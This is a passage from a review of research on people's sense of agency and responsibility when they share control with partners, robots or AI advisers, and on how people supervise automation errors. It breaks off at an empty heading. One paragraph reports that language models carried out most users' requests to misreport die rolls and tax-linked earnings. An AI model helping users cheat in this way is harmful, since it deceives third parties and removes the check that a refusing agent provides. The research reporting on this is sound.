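In *Beyond self-serving bias* (2017), Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues had people press a button to stop a ball from rolling off the end of a slope. They believed that a co-player in the next room could also stop the ball, but a program controlled the co-player. Participants reported less control over the outcome when the co-player could have acted, even though it was always clear who had stopped the ball.

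The researchers also recorded the feedback-related negativity, an electrical brain response that appears roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds after someone learns a result. It was smaller when the co-player could have acted, which suggests that people monitored the outcomes less closely and that the lower ratings were not just excuses they made up when asked.

The 2018 study used a balloon that inflated towards a pin. Participants lost 80 to 99 points if it burst and 1 to 30 points if they stopped it, losing fewer the longer they waited. If the co-player stopped it, they lost nothing. The main analysis covered only the trials in which 20 people, playing in a brain scanner, stopped the balloon themselves. They rated their control about half a point lower on an eight-point scale when the co-player could have acted. The drop was similar whether they had lost many points or few, so they were not simply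 blaming the co-player for bad results.

The scans partly supported the idea that a partner complicates the choice. Several brain regions associated with thinking about other people's minds were more active when there was a co-player. One of these was the precuneus, and people reported less control on trials when it was more active. But this relationship was no longer significant after correction for testing four regions (p = 0.068), and a further analysis gave no evidence that precuneus activity explained the co-player's effect on the ratings.

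The left angular gyrus, which earlier work had linked to difficult choices, was also more active when people felt less in control. The co-player's presence did not change activity there, but it should have if a partner makes choosing harder in the same way that other difficulties do. These results are evidence against the ambiguity explanation, at least as a full account, but they do not establish the alternative.

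### Sharing a choice with other people

In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (2022), El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami varied how many people shared a decision. Forty participants picked one of two gambles while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from their brain activity. They decided alone, with one other player, or in a group of five by majority vote. In pairs, only one player's choice counted. In a fourth condition, another player decided for them and they just pressed a button they were assigned.

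Participants rated how responsible they felt for the outcome. Ratings were 0.76 standard deviations lower when they decided in a pair than when they decided alone. Ratings fell by a further 0.24 standard deviations when they decided in a group, and by another 0.96 when someone else decided.

These ratings roughly followed how much say people had. In a pair, a person's choice settles the matter half the time. In a group of five, one vote is decisive only if the other four split evenly, which happens three times in eight if they choose at random. A fall in felt responsibility is accurate in that case, unlike in the stopping games, where participants rated outcomes that their own press had just produced. (Nobody could actually improve their chances of winning, because the researchers had fixed wins at 50 percent in every condition, but participants did not know this.)

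The brain's response to the result, again between 200 and 300 milliseconds, weakened as responsibility fell, for both wins and losses. El Zein and colleagues acknowledge that differences in learning could have contributed, since participants thought they were learning which gambles paid best. Signs of preparing to move the hand were also weaker before shared choices, which would mean that sharing affects people before they know the outcome. That evidence is thin, because the effect passed the usual threshold for statistical significance only in a one-sided test.

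People's responsibility ratings also rose more after a winning gamble if the others had agreed with their choice than if they had chosen alone. They did not disown losses more with others than alone.

The question here was about responsibility, whereas Beyer and colleagues asked about control. Gutzeit, Forster and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explicit Sense of Agency Ratings Capture Distinct Constructs* that researchers often treat such ratings as interchangeable without knowing whether they measure the same thing. A person can feel less responsible for a group's decision just because the group is officially in charge of it.

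### A robot and an air pump

In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) replaced the human partner with Cozmo, a small toy robot. Thirty people played the balloon game by tapping a cube, and in half the blocks the robot sat opposite with a cube of its own. The researchers programmed it to act on 60 percent of these joint trials, but only if the balloon reached 90 percent of its inflation before the person stopped it. In the other blocks, the robot drove away from its cube and went to sleep.

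When people stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control at an average of 6.50 out of 8 alone and 6.23 with the robot. They lost slightly fewer points with the robot, so worse results cannot explain their lower ratings of control.

Another 30 people played with two air pumps instead of the robot. The new pump always worked. The old one sometimes broke down before the balloon burst, which saved the participant from losing points, as the robot's taps had. The breakdowns followed the same schedule as the taps. Control ratings averaged 5.82 with the new pump and 5.72 with the old one, which was not a significant difference. In a third experiment, 26 people played with the robot on one day and a human on another. Across both days, ratings fell from 6.58 when people played alone to 6.28 when they played with a partner, and the kind of partner made no significant difference.

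Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people attributed intentions to the robot, and that thinking about what it might do interfered with planning their own action. The pump result counts against a simpler explanation, that people gave lower ratings because pressing really did make less difference with a partner. Participants lost about 90 points when a balloon burst and about 10 when they stopped it, so stopping it saved about 80 when they played alone. When something else would step in on 60 percent of trials, not acting lost them only about 36 points on average, so stopping the balloon saved about 26. The old pump reduced the value of acting by about as much as the robot did, yet ratings hardly changed.

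However, the evidence for a difference between the robot and the pump is weaker than it looks. The drops were 0.27 and 0.10 points, in different people. Ciardo and colleagues did not compare the drops directly, and finding a significant drop in only one group does not show that the groups differ. The robot also differed from the pump in ways other than apparent intention. It moved about and had points of its own to lose, and the instructions described it as trying to improve its score.

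### When people attribute intentions to machines

If attributing intentions causes the drop, people who see more of a mind in the machine should lose more of their sense of control. But Ciardo and colleagues found that how lifelike or intelligent participants considered the robot did not predict their control ratings.

Studies of temporal binding give clearer evidence that people's view of the robot matters, though for actions they only watch. People sometimes show binding for such actions, which researchers interpret as vicarious agency, a sense of agency over somebody else's action. In *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors* (Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues, 2025), participants watched a Cozmo robot press a key that produced a tone. Binding was stronger in people who had first played a social game with the robot than in people who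 had handled it as a mechanical object. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* (Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues, 2022), which used a humanoid robot, found more vicarious agency in people who were more inclined to attribute intentions to robots.

People who see intentions in a machine may therefore feel less control over their own actions but some agency over the machine's. The review *Social Agency as a continuum* offers a way to reconcile these effects by proposing that people feel more agency the more they cooperate. Two people who carry a sofa together can feel that "we" moved it. In the balloon game, the players do not coordinate, and each has to guess what the other will do. When one person leads and another follows, the leader can feel agency over the follower's actions, while the follower feels less over their own.

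### A virtual partner

*Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) tested whether the partner needs a body, and measured both binding and control ratings. Ciardo and colleagues had suspected that a body matters, because a computer program cannot handle physical objects.

Participants in this online experiment watched a circle grow and pressed the space bar to stop it. They lost points on every trial. Waiting longer reduced the loss, but they lost the most if the circle turned red before anyone stopped it. They played alone or with "Bobby", a virtual partner shown as a smiling emoji. Bobby was a program set to act on 30 percent of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80 percent of its maximum size.

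A tone sounded when the participant pressed the bar, and the circle changed colour 600, 800 or 1,000 milliseconds later. Participants held down the space bar to reproduce this interval, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. A lower binding score means the interval seemed shorter, so binding was stronger. Le and colleagues used only the trials in which participants had acted.

A second experiment used longer intervals and added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act. The researchers analysed data from 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second.

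| Condition | Control rating, first experiment | Binding score, first experiment | Control rating, second experiment | Binding score, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 0.98 | 71.6 | 0.89 |
| Partner only watches | Not tested | Not tested | 69.7 | 0.87 |
| Partner can act | 63.5 | 0.91 | 62.0 | 0.84 |

When Bobby could act, people felt less in control but showed stronger binding. For comparison, when participants in the first experiment just watched the circle stop by itself, the control rating was 32.1 and the binding score 1.10.

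The fall in ratings is well supported, since it appeared in both experiments and ratings were clearly lower when Bobby could act than when it only watched. A partner therefore does not need a physical body to lower people's ratings, although Le and colleagues introduced Bobby in a way that encouraged people to see it as having intentions. As with the toy robot, people's general tendency to see human qualities in machines did not predict their ratings.

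The increase in binding is less certain. Le and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit a difference than no difference, and treated values above 3 as support for a difference. The factor for binding was 2.31 in the first experiment and 3 after both experiments, compared with more than 1,000 for the ratings. Binding when Bobby only watched did not differ significantly from binding when people played alone. But binding was also not significantly stronger when Bobby could act than when it only watched, so the experiment does not establish that Bobby's ability to act strengthened binding.

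### Whether people left more to the partner

In the first experiment, participants acted on 82 percent of trials when alone and 68 percent with Bobby; in the second, the figures were 83 and 66 percent. Bobby's own actions could explain the whole drop, without any slackening by participants, because it took some trials before they could respond. If Bobby had always acted first on its 30 percent of trials, and participants had acted on 82 percent of the rest, they would have acted on only about 58 percent overall. How often people acted did not predict their control ratings or their binding.

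Ciardo and colleagues programmed their robot not to act on 24 of the 60 joint trials, which left the balloon entirely to the participant. Balloons burst on 14.3 percent of the joint trials, or about 8.6 of the 60. If all of these bursts happened in those 24 trials, participants lost 36 percent of the balloons that depended on them, compared with 21 percent when they played alone. The same calculation for the air pumps gives 14 percent with the old pump and 11 percent with the new one.

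People therefore seem to have left more to the robot. However, some of the bursts may have happened because the robot tapped too late, since its commands travelled over a slow wireless link. Waiting was also a reasonable gamble, because participants lost nothing if the robot stopped the balloon, although they could not tell which balloons it would leave to them.

### Why ratings and binding moved in opposite directions

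Le and colleagues argue that the two measures reflect different processes. When people rate their control, they consciously divide responsibility between themselves and the partner. Binding, they suggest, reflects how strongly the mind links an action to its effect, and that link may become stronger when the person needs to distinguish their own actions from another agent's. This account fits the results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them and had made no prediction about binding.

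They also suggest that a partner gives people more choice. Someone playing alone has to act or take the maximum loss, whereas someone with a partner can act or wait. Deciding to act when one could have waited might strengthen binding, but the evidence that choice has this effect is mixed.

The difference could also come partly from which trials remained in the analysis. Bobby acted only on large circles, so it removed some of the trials in which participants had waited longest. The remaining trials would include a higher share of early stops, which lost more points. Larger losses lowered control ratings in the balloon games, and Le and colleagues did not adjust for them. This cannot fully explain the drop in ratings, because Beyer and colleagues and Ciardo and colleagues accounted for losses and still found one. The selection of trials might matter more for binding, if people judge intervals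 differently after an early, unhurried press.

It is also possible that binding did not change at all. Le and colleagues report a significant interaction between the partner condition and the type of measure, which they take to confirm that the two measures responded differently. But the ratings go up to 100 while the binding scores stay close to 1, so the change in ratings could produce this interaction without any change in binding. A replication that tested binding alone, with the partner taking actions of random size, would be more informative than the combined analysis.

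### From a game partner to an AI agent

Like an AI agent, Bobby is software that can act without being asked. It also gives people a reason to hold back, since they lose something by acting and the machine may do the job for them. If the lower ratings carry over to AI agents, people who work with one could feel less in control even of the parts they do themselves. An agent that converses and explains its plans may encourage people to attribute intentions to it at least as much as a smiling emoji does.

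However, working with an AI agent differs from playing these games, in which person and machine are equals who can each make the same simple move, and the machine never makes it wrongly. An AI agent usually does work that the person has requested and will have to judge afterwards. This is closer to leading a follower, and leaders can feel some agency over what a follower does, as Didion and colleagues' participants did when they instructed a computer.

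The games correspond better to shared checking. Suppose a programmer and an automated reviewer both examine an agent's code, and either can block a faulty change. The programmer may wait for the reviewer to act, as players waited for the robot, and then nobody stops the faults that the reviewer misses. The weaker brain responses to outcomes when players had human partners add to this concern, although a weaker response to a score on a screen is far from evidence that someone would overlook a bug. Players also learned within seconds whether their partner had stepped in, whereas a programmer may not find out for weeks that the reviewer missed a fault.

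## Experiments on delegating moral decisions to machines

People who hand a machine part of a decision that could harm or cheat someone may feel less agency over the result, accept less responsibility for it, or decide differently. These effects need not occur together. A drone operator who fires on an AI's advice might feel that the strike was not their doing and still accept full responsibility for it. Another might feel entirely in control, yet fire more often than they would have alone.

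### Giving and taking orders

Earlier research had found that people show weaker temporal binding when an experimenter orders them to give someone a painful electric shock than when they choose to do so. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) investigated whether the sense of agency passes to the person who gives the order.

Thirty-six women took part in groups of three, and each took a turn as commander, executor and victim. The executor pressed one of two keys, and a tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later. One key also gave the victim a real shock and earned the executor 5 cents. In some blocks, the executor chose the key while the commander watched. In others, the commander told the executor which key to press, and both earned the money. The commander and the executor each estimated the time between the key press and the tone.

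| Who decided | Executor's average estimate (ms) | Commander's average estimate (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Executor | 437 | 475 |
| Commander | 487 | 477 |

Following orders lengthened the executors' estimates by 50 milliseconds, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. But commanders showed no more binding when they gave the orders than when they only watched, so the agency that executors lost apparently did not pass to anyone. The same women showed stronger binding when they both made the decision and pressed the key (estimates of 437 milliseconds, against 477 when they gave orders).

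Commanders in this experiment only spoke, so they may have shown less binding simply because they did not move. In a second experiment, with 33 women, commanders pressed a key that displayed the order on the executor's screen and estimated the time from that press to the tone. Their binding was no stronger when the executor had to obey than when she could refuse. But this interval included the executor's reaction time, so it was longer and more variable, which makes a difference harder to detect.

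In the first experiment, women rated their responsibility at 89 percent when they chose and acted, 82 percent when they gave orders and 41 percent when they followed them. In the second, commanders rated theirs at 90 percent when the executor had to obey and 42 percent when she could refuse. Commanders therefore knew how much say they had, although their binding did not reflect it.

The effect on behaviour was inconsistent. Women gave slightly more shocks as commanders than as free executors in the first experiment (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60), but fewer in the second (31.3 against 36.3). Caspar and colleagues suspect that executors gave more shocks in the second experiment because the victim could no longer tell whose decision it was.

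### Commanding a machine

Whether people instruct a machine or command a person, they make the decision and leave the action to another. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) compared the two. Participants sent an order to shock or spare a victim, and either a person or a simple mechanical device pressed the button. The researchers expected a stronger sense of agency with the device, because people can share responsibility with another person more easily than with a machine.

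The binding results did not support this. People who decided for themselves showed no more binding than people who passed on the experimenter's order, whether a person or the device gave the shock. But one brain response that the researchers used to study how people process a victim's pain was larger when the device gave the shock. In a separate brain-scanning experiment, activity in empathy-related regions was equally low in people who decided and people who passed on orders, and lower in both groups than in people in an earlier study who had delivered the shocks themselves.

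Commanding a simple machine therefore seems to affect binding much as commanding a person does. Didion and colleagues found a similar result in a harmless game, where choosing the character's direction did not strengthen binding. The device is less comparable to an AI agent, because it had no discretion and pressed exactly the button that the participant had chosen.

### Drone operators with an AI adviser

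An AI can also advise on a moral decision and leave the action to the person. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) introduced a task to study this with 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The cadets played drone operators and saw allied troops and, on most trials, one enemy. If they left the enemy alone, five allies would die. If they attacked, the enemy would die, but there was a 10 to 50 percent risk of also killing 10, 20 or 30 nearby allies. For example, an attack that put 20 allies at a 40 percent risk would kill 20 × 0.4 = 8 of them on average, which is worse than losing five. Other trials had no enemy or no risk to allies.

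The cadets completed one block with a basic visual aid, one in which the system also rated the risk of attacking, and one in which it recommended the choice with the lower expected losses. After each block, they rated their responsibility for their decisions from −100 to 100. The average fell from 84 with the basic aid to 72 with the risk rating and 59 with the recommendation, although the last two did not differ significantly. Binding did not change with the kind of help.

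The cadets attacked on 54 percent of the morally difficult trials, and the kind of help they received made no significant difference to this rate. The attack rate could hardly have shown whether the system's recommendations influenced the cadets, because a cadet who followed all of them would also have attacked on about half of the difficult trials (seven or eight of 15).

In the main study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue again had cadets decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets worked without an AI in one block, with an aggressive AI adviser in another and with a conservative one in a third. The two AIs favoured different choices, so their influence could be seen in the cadets' decisions. The AI's input affected those decisions in morally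 difficult situations.

The cadets also accepted less responsibility when they worked with either AI. Since this included the conservative AI, they were not just using the machine to excuse extra attacks. Binding was stronger in morally difficult situations than in easy ones, but this was an effect of the dilemma, not the AI. The pilot study found the reverse, with cadets underestimating the interval by 119 milliseconds on difficult trials and by about 146 on the others. The effect of moral difficulty on binding is therefore unsettled.

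In a follow-up, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 seconds or 4 seconds to decide, with and without an AI's recommendation. The scenarios now included risks to civilians and infrastructure. Participants saw the outcome of each decision and then rated their responsibility on the same scale as before. Ratings averaged 69 with the AI and 75 without it, and 71 under high time pressure and 73 under low, which are small drops on a 200-point scale. Participants attacked in 60 percent of the difficult scenarios, and the paper reports no effect on attacks other than that of scenario type.

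*Split-Second Decisions* describes an experiment that tested whether cadets and officers would follow bad advice from an AI when they were in a hurry. Some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. The AI made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure did not add to this effect. Participants felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially under high time pressure, but seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when it made a mistake. If so, they sometimes followed its advice even after noticing that something was wrong.

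All of these tasks allow only two answers, attack or don't attack. *Robots in the moral loop* criticises most earlier research on machines and moral choices for the same restriction. A real operator might be able to wait, look for more information or ask a superior, and with those options may be less likely to follow an AI than someone forced to choose.

### Reversing a decision when a robot disagrees

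In the drone studies, participants saw the recommendation before they decided. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had participants make an initial decision before seeing the recommendation, which shows more clearly when a machine changes someone's mind.

Participants watched eight images flash past, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it contained enemies or civilians and rated their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and never learned whether they had been right. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its answers were random.

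| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's physical presence made no difference in the laboratory, and making it more humanlike had only a small effect online. People changed their answers more often if they thought the robot was intelligent. In the laboratory, people who changed an answer had been less confident in it (49 out of 100 on average) than people who kept theirs (66). Those who changed were no more confident afterwards.

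Changing an uncertain answer is reasonable if the adviser is better at the task, and participants had little chance to discover that the robot was not. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would have disagreed about four times in 12 with a person who was right 72 percent of the time. The actual robot disagreed six times, and few people would notice the difference. The experiment therefore shows that people readily trust an AI that has not demonstrated any skill, but not that they would keep trusting it after seeing its mistakes.

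Participants had full control of the missile throughout. Holbrook and colleagues report no measure of participants' sense of agency or responsibility, so nobody knows whether those who deferred to the robot felt that the decision was still theirs.

### Giving less and cheating more

People may also bring in a machine because it makes a selfish choice more comfortable. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, asked people to divide $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35 percent chose this anyway, and they gave the recipient significantly less than others did. A control condition used an ordinary computer program instead of the AI.

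Because people chose whether to involve ChatGPT, those who did may already have intended to give less. But generous people were more likely to involve it, perhaps because keeping the money would otherwise have troubled them more. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people used the AI to offload some of their own responsibility.

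Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, examined how the way of giving instructions affects cheating. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. They either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. In the first experiment, which had 597 participants, those assigned to a machine had to use it. In the second, with 801, they could choose, and about half delegated. Both experiments gave almost the same results:

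| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. This fits the drop in honesty when people used the dial or the training data, but it does not explain why honesty also fell when they had to specify every false report, which the researchers had not expected.

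The dial's design may exaggerate its effect on honesty. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose a setting at random would have been classed as honest about 14 percent of the time. The findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of the honesty categories, but careless settings would have raised the reported rolls too.

A third experiment compared the instructions that 390 participants wrote, in ordinary language, for people and for machines. About a quarter of the participants asked for some cheating, and participants asked for no more of it from machines than from people. In a fourth experiment, participants had to declare earnings subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare slightly less of the income than they wanted people to declare (82.9 against 85.0 percent).

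Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing could cost them money. Four language models released in 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95 percent of such requests in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced the models' cheating the most, while general reminders about honesty worked less well. Newer models may respond differently.

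A subordinate who refuses to lie stops the person in charge from using them to cheat. A machine that obeys every order gives its user more actual control but removes that safeguard.

Delegation can also make people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Programming an agent in advance may encourage people to plan for the group, whereas in the die task the only way to gain was to cheat.

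### Agency, responsibility and the decision itself

None of these experiments shows that feeling less agency caused people to decide differently. The 2018 shock experiments, the drone pilot and the main drone study measured binding, responsibility and decisions. In these studies, binding and responsibility often diverged, as binding and control ratings do in simpler tasks. The two time-pressure papers report responsibility and decisions but not binding. Holbrook and colleagues measured decisions and confidence, and Tontrup and Sprigman measured how much people gave and how responsible they considered the AI. Köbis and colleagues asked about control, guilt and responsibility only at the end, and found no clear pattern in the moral emotions they measured.

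*The obedient mind and the volitional brain* suggests that people who keep their sense of agency under orders might be less prone to obey orders they should refuse. The 2018 experiments offer little support for extending this idea to commanders. Binding fell more in some women than in others when they gave an order instead of acting themselves, but the size of this drop did not predict how many more shocks they gave as commanders.

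### Who takes the blame

Responsibility also depends on how other people judge the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. An operator who must approve an AI's target within four seconds, with no means of checking it, would be in this position. *Who is controlling whom?* similarly warns that when AI is used in security, people who keep the final decision could become "moral scapegoats" for the system's mistakes.

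Conversely, a person can keep control but avoid the blame. Someone who keeps most of the $10 and has ChatGPT handle the transfer comes close to doing this. The cadets are a milder case, because they could reject any recommendation but still accepted less responsibility when they received one. Some of that drop may be fair, since the system contributed to the decision.

Blaming an AI's advice for a selfish choice seems to work about as well as blaming a person's, at least for avoiding punishment. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), evaluators punished selfish people less if an adviser had recommended the selfish choice than if there had been no advice. The evaluators held people more responsible for following an AI's advice than a human's, but punished them equally.

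Outsiders do not always make the human a scapegoat. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* compared descriptions of a legal decision with low, moderate and high AI involvement. From low to high involvement, average ratings of control fell from 5.1 to 3.3 out of 7, and ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9. Ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 2.0 to 4.8. But the descriptions stated how much authority the human had. After a real accident, outsiders may know only that somebody pressed "approve" and assume that this person could have prevented it.

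## Whether supervisors notice and correct the machine's errors

A person who approves a machine's work can prevent a failure only if they notice the error and know what to do about it. A pilot, for example, may overlook a fault until it is too late, or may see at once that the autopilot has switched off but then fly badly. Human-factors researchers studied both kinds of mistake long before anyone linked them to the sense of agency, and found several explanations that don't involve it.

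### Failures that people overlook

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments in which 40 people operated a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

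After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues described these results as the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance.

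Divided attention explains both results better than a loss of agency does. Someone with three tasks has to decide how often to check each one, and may check a routine less often if its behaviour never changes. Loss of agency is a hard explanation to support because the routine did the same job, and participants had the same power to step in, whether its reliability was constant or variable. People who only had to monitor the routine also had no more control over it than people who were also steering, yet they caught its failures.

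The experimenters did not measure how much control participants felt they had, so the sense of agency could still have played some part. People whose routine kept getting worse and then better might have felt more needed. However, in the steering experiments, people felt more in control when things went well, even if a computer was responsible. If the same is true of monitoring, people with a highly reliable routine may have felt more in control while catching fewer of its failures.

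A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues supports the general pattern. More automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the automation worked, but made people perform worse when it failed. This harm was most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. The meta-analysis covered performance, workload and people's awareness of the situation, but not their sense of agency.

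### Taking over after a failure

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether people who lose this awareness are slower to take over when automation fails. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and then made it fail. People with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought people probably lost awareness because automation had turned them from active into passive processors of information.

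This result is closer to what the agency hypothesis predicts, because people with less control handled the failure worse. But they also knew less about the alternative routes, which people have to compare when they choose a route themselves but may never look at when they merely accept one. When the expert system fails, this lack of knowledge would slow them down however much in control they felt.

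In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) measured performance and situation awareness in separate trials. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for those that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. The computer's help was set at one of ten levels, from none to full automation.

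Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the computer handed over full manual control at three random moments, for one minute each. In the other two, the simulation froze three times while students answered questions about the state of the display and what would happen next.

While the automation worked, the number of boxes that slipped through was highest under manual control and fell as the level of automation rose. Automation therefore caught boxes that people would have missed, though it can leave people less able to recover when it fails.

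The handovers tested only whether students could take over, because the computer imposed each one and students did not have to notice that anything had gone wrong. The 1993 experiments mainly tested whether people noticed problems. A weaker sense of agency could affect one ability without affecting the other. For example, a disengaged operator might miss a warning light but handle the fault well once a colleague pointed it out.

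### Brain signals that follow a person's own errors

Researchers have also looked for signs of error detection in the brain, mostly with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017) review this work in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* and ask how far it applies to people who supervise machines.

The work began with the observation that people often know they have made a mistake before anyone tells them. In an experiment by Rabbitt in the 1960s, people who had to choose quickly among ten responses could correct all of their errors without any feedback. EEG studies later found several signals that accompany such errors:

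| Signal | When it appears | What it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Error-related negativity | 50–100 ms after the response | The person's own error; a smaller version follows correct responses |
| Error positivity | 350–500 ms after the response | The person's own error, particularly if they are aware of it |
| Feedback-related negativity | 250–300 ms after the feedback | A result that is worse than expected |

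An early theory, similar to the comparator model of the sense of agency, holds that the error-related negativity arises from a mismatch between a copy of the motor command and the response the person intended. If this were the whole explanation, supervisors would not produce the signal when a machine makes a mistake, because they issued no motor command.

However, this theory does not explain why similar signals follow correct responses and unfavourable feedback. A later theory holds that the brain predicts outcomes and responds most strongly when an expected outcome does not occur. The person does not need to move for this to happen, so a supervisor who expects the machine to turn left could show the signal when it turns right.

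Zubarev and colleagues (2018) compared brain activity after people's own movement errors, after negative feedback and after wrong output from a brain–computer interface, a device that turns brain activity into commands. The activity came from highly overlapping sources in the middle of the frontal and parietal cortex. This is evidence that a supervisor's brain can use much the same system for a machine's errors as for the supervisor's own, but the supervisor has to have an expectation about what the machine should do.

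### Weaker signals for a machine's errors

People who watch someone else make a mistake show brain signals similar to those that follow their own mistakes, with an early negative voltage and then a later positive one. In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, De Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018) investigated whether these signals also appear when people watch an automated agent make mistakes, and whether the size of the signals indicates how much people trust the agent. If it does, researchers could track a supervisor's trust without interrupting to ask.

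*Human or not human?* (Somon and colleagues, 2019) compared people's responses to errors made by a person and by a machine. Participants supervised another person or an automated system performing a flanker task, in which the correct answer depends on the direction of one arrowhead and the surrounding arrowheads are distractions. Both kinds of error produced the early negative and later positive signals, but the later signal was significantly smaller for the system's errors. It was also smaller when the task was difficult, whether the person or the system made the error.

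Researchers associate the later signal with attention and information processing, so people may have processed the system's errors less thoroughly. Somon's group suggest complacency as a possible reason in their 2022 paper on supervising an autopilot. They also mention that people respond more strongly to errors made by someone they resemble, empathise with or attribute intentions to. A weaker sense of agency does not easily explain the difference, because participants only watched both agents and did not cause the errors of either.

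The researchers had not clearly predicted this result and called for replications with other tasks. Other evidence is mixed. When people steered jointly with a computer agent, their brains responded more strongly to their own errors than to the agent's. But in an experiment where people coordinated their actions with a partner, some responses were stronger with a robot than with a human.

Whether people share a goal with a machine may also affect how closely they monitor it. In a brain-imaging study, Musco and colleagues (2025) found that people monitored a partner's actions more strongly when they shared a goal, whether or not the partner was human. In *Error monitoring and performance in human-AI teams* (2025), people's brains responded to an algorithm's errors whether they were collaborating with it or competing against it. People worked faster and made fewer errors of their own when competing.

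The weaker signal for machines resembles findings by Beyer and colleagues and by El Zein and colleagues, whose participants had weaker brain responses to outcomes when they shared control or decisions. A signal can shrink because someone pays less attention, or because the error is easy to recognise and needs less processing, so researchers also need to count the errors people catch.

### Supervising a simulated autopilot

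In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) recorded both brain activity and judgements of errors in a task closer to real supervision. They analysed data from 18 of the 20 people they recruited, because the other two recordings were too noisy.

Participants watched an aircraft fly across a radar display towards an obstacle. The simulator announced whether it would turn left or right to avoid the obstacle. Five other obstacles determined which direction was correct. In the easy condition, all five were lined up on one side, so the aircraft had to turn to the other. In the difficult condition, they were scattered across the upper part of the screen.

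Each trial had four steps:

1. The simulator displayed an arrow showing which way it would turn, and the picture froze.
2. After one second, a circle around the aircraft turned green, and participants clicked "Correct" or "Error". They could take as long as they liked.
3. The aircraft turned in the direction that the simulator had chosen, whatever the participant had answered.
4. A message told the participant whether the manoeuvre had succeeded.

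Each person judged 300 manoeuvres over two days, 120 of which were wrong. On average, they judged 97.6 percent correctly. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between easy and difficult layouts, or between the beginning and the end of the experiment.

The 97.6 percent figure includes good manoeuvres that participants recognised as good. But each person misjudged only about seven of the 300 manoeuvres. Even if all seven were missed errors, participants still caught about 94 percent of the simulator's errors.

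### Changes in brain activity during the task

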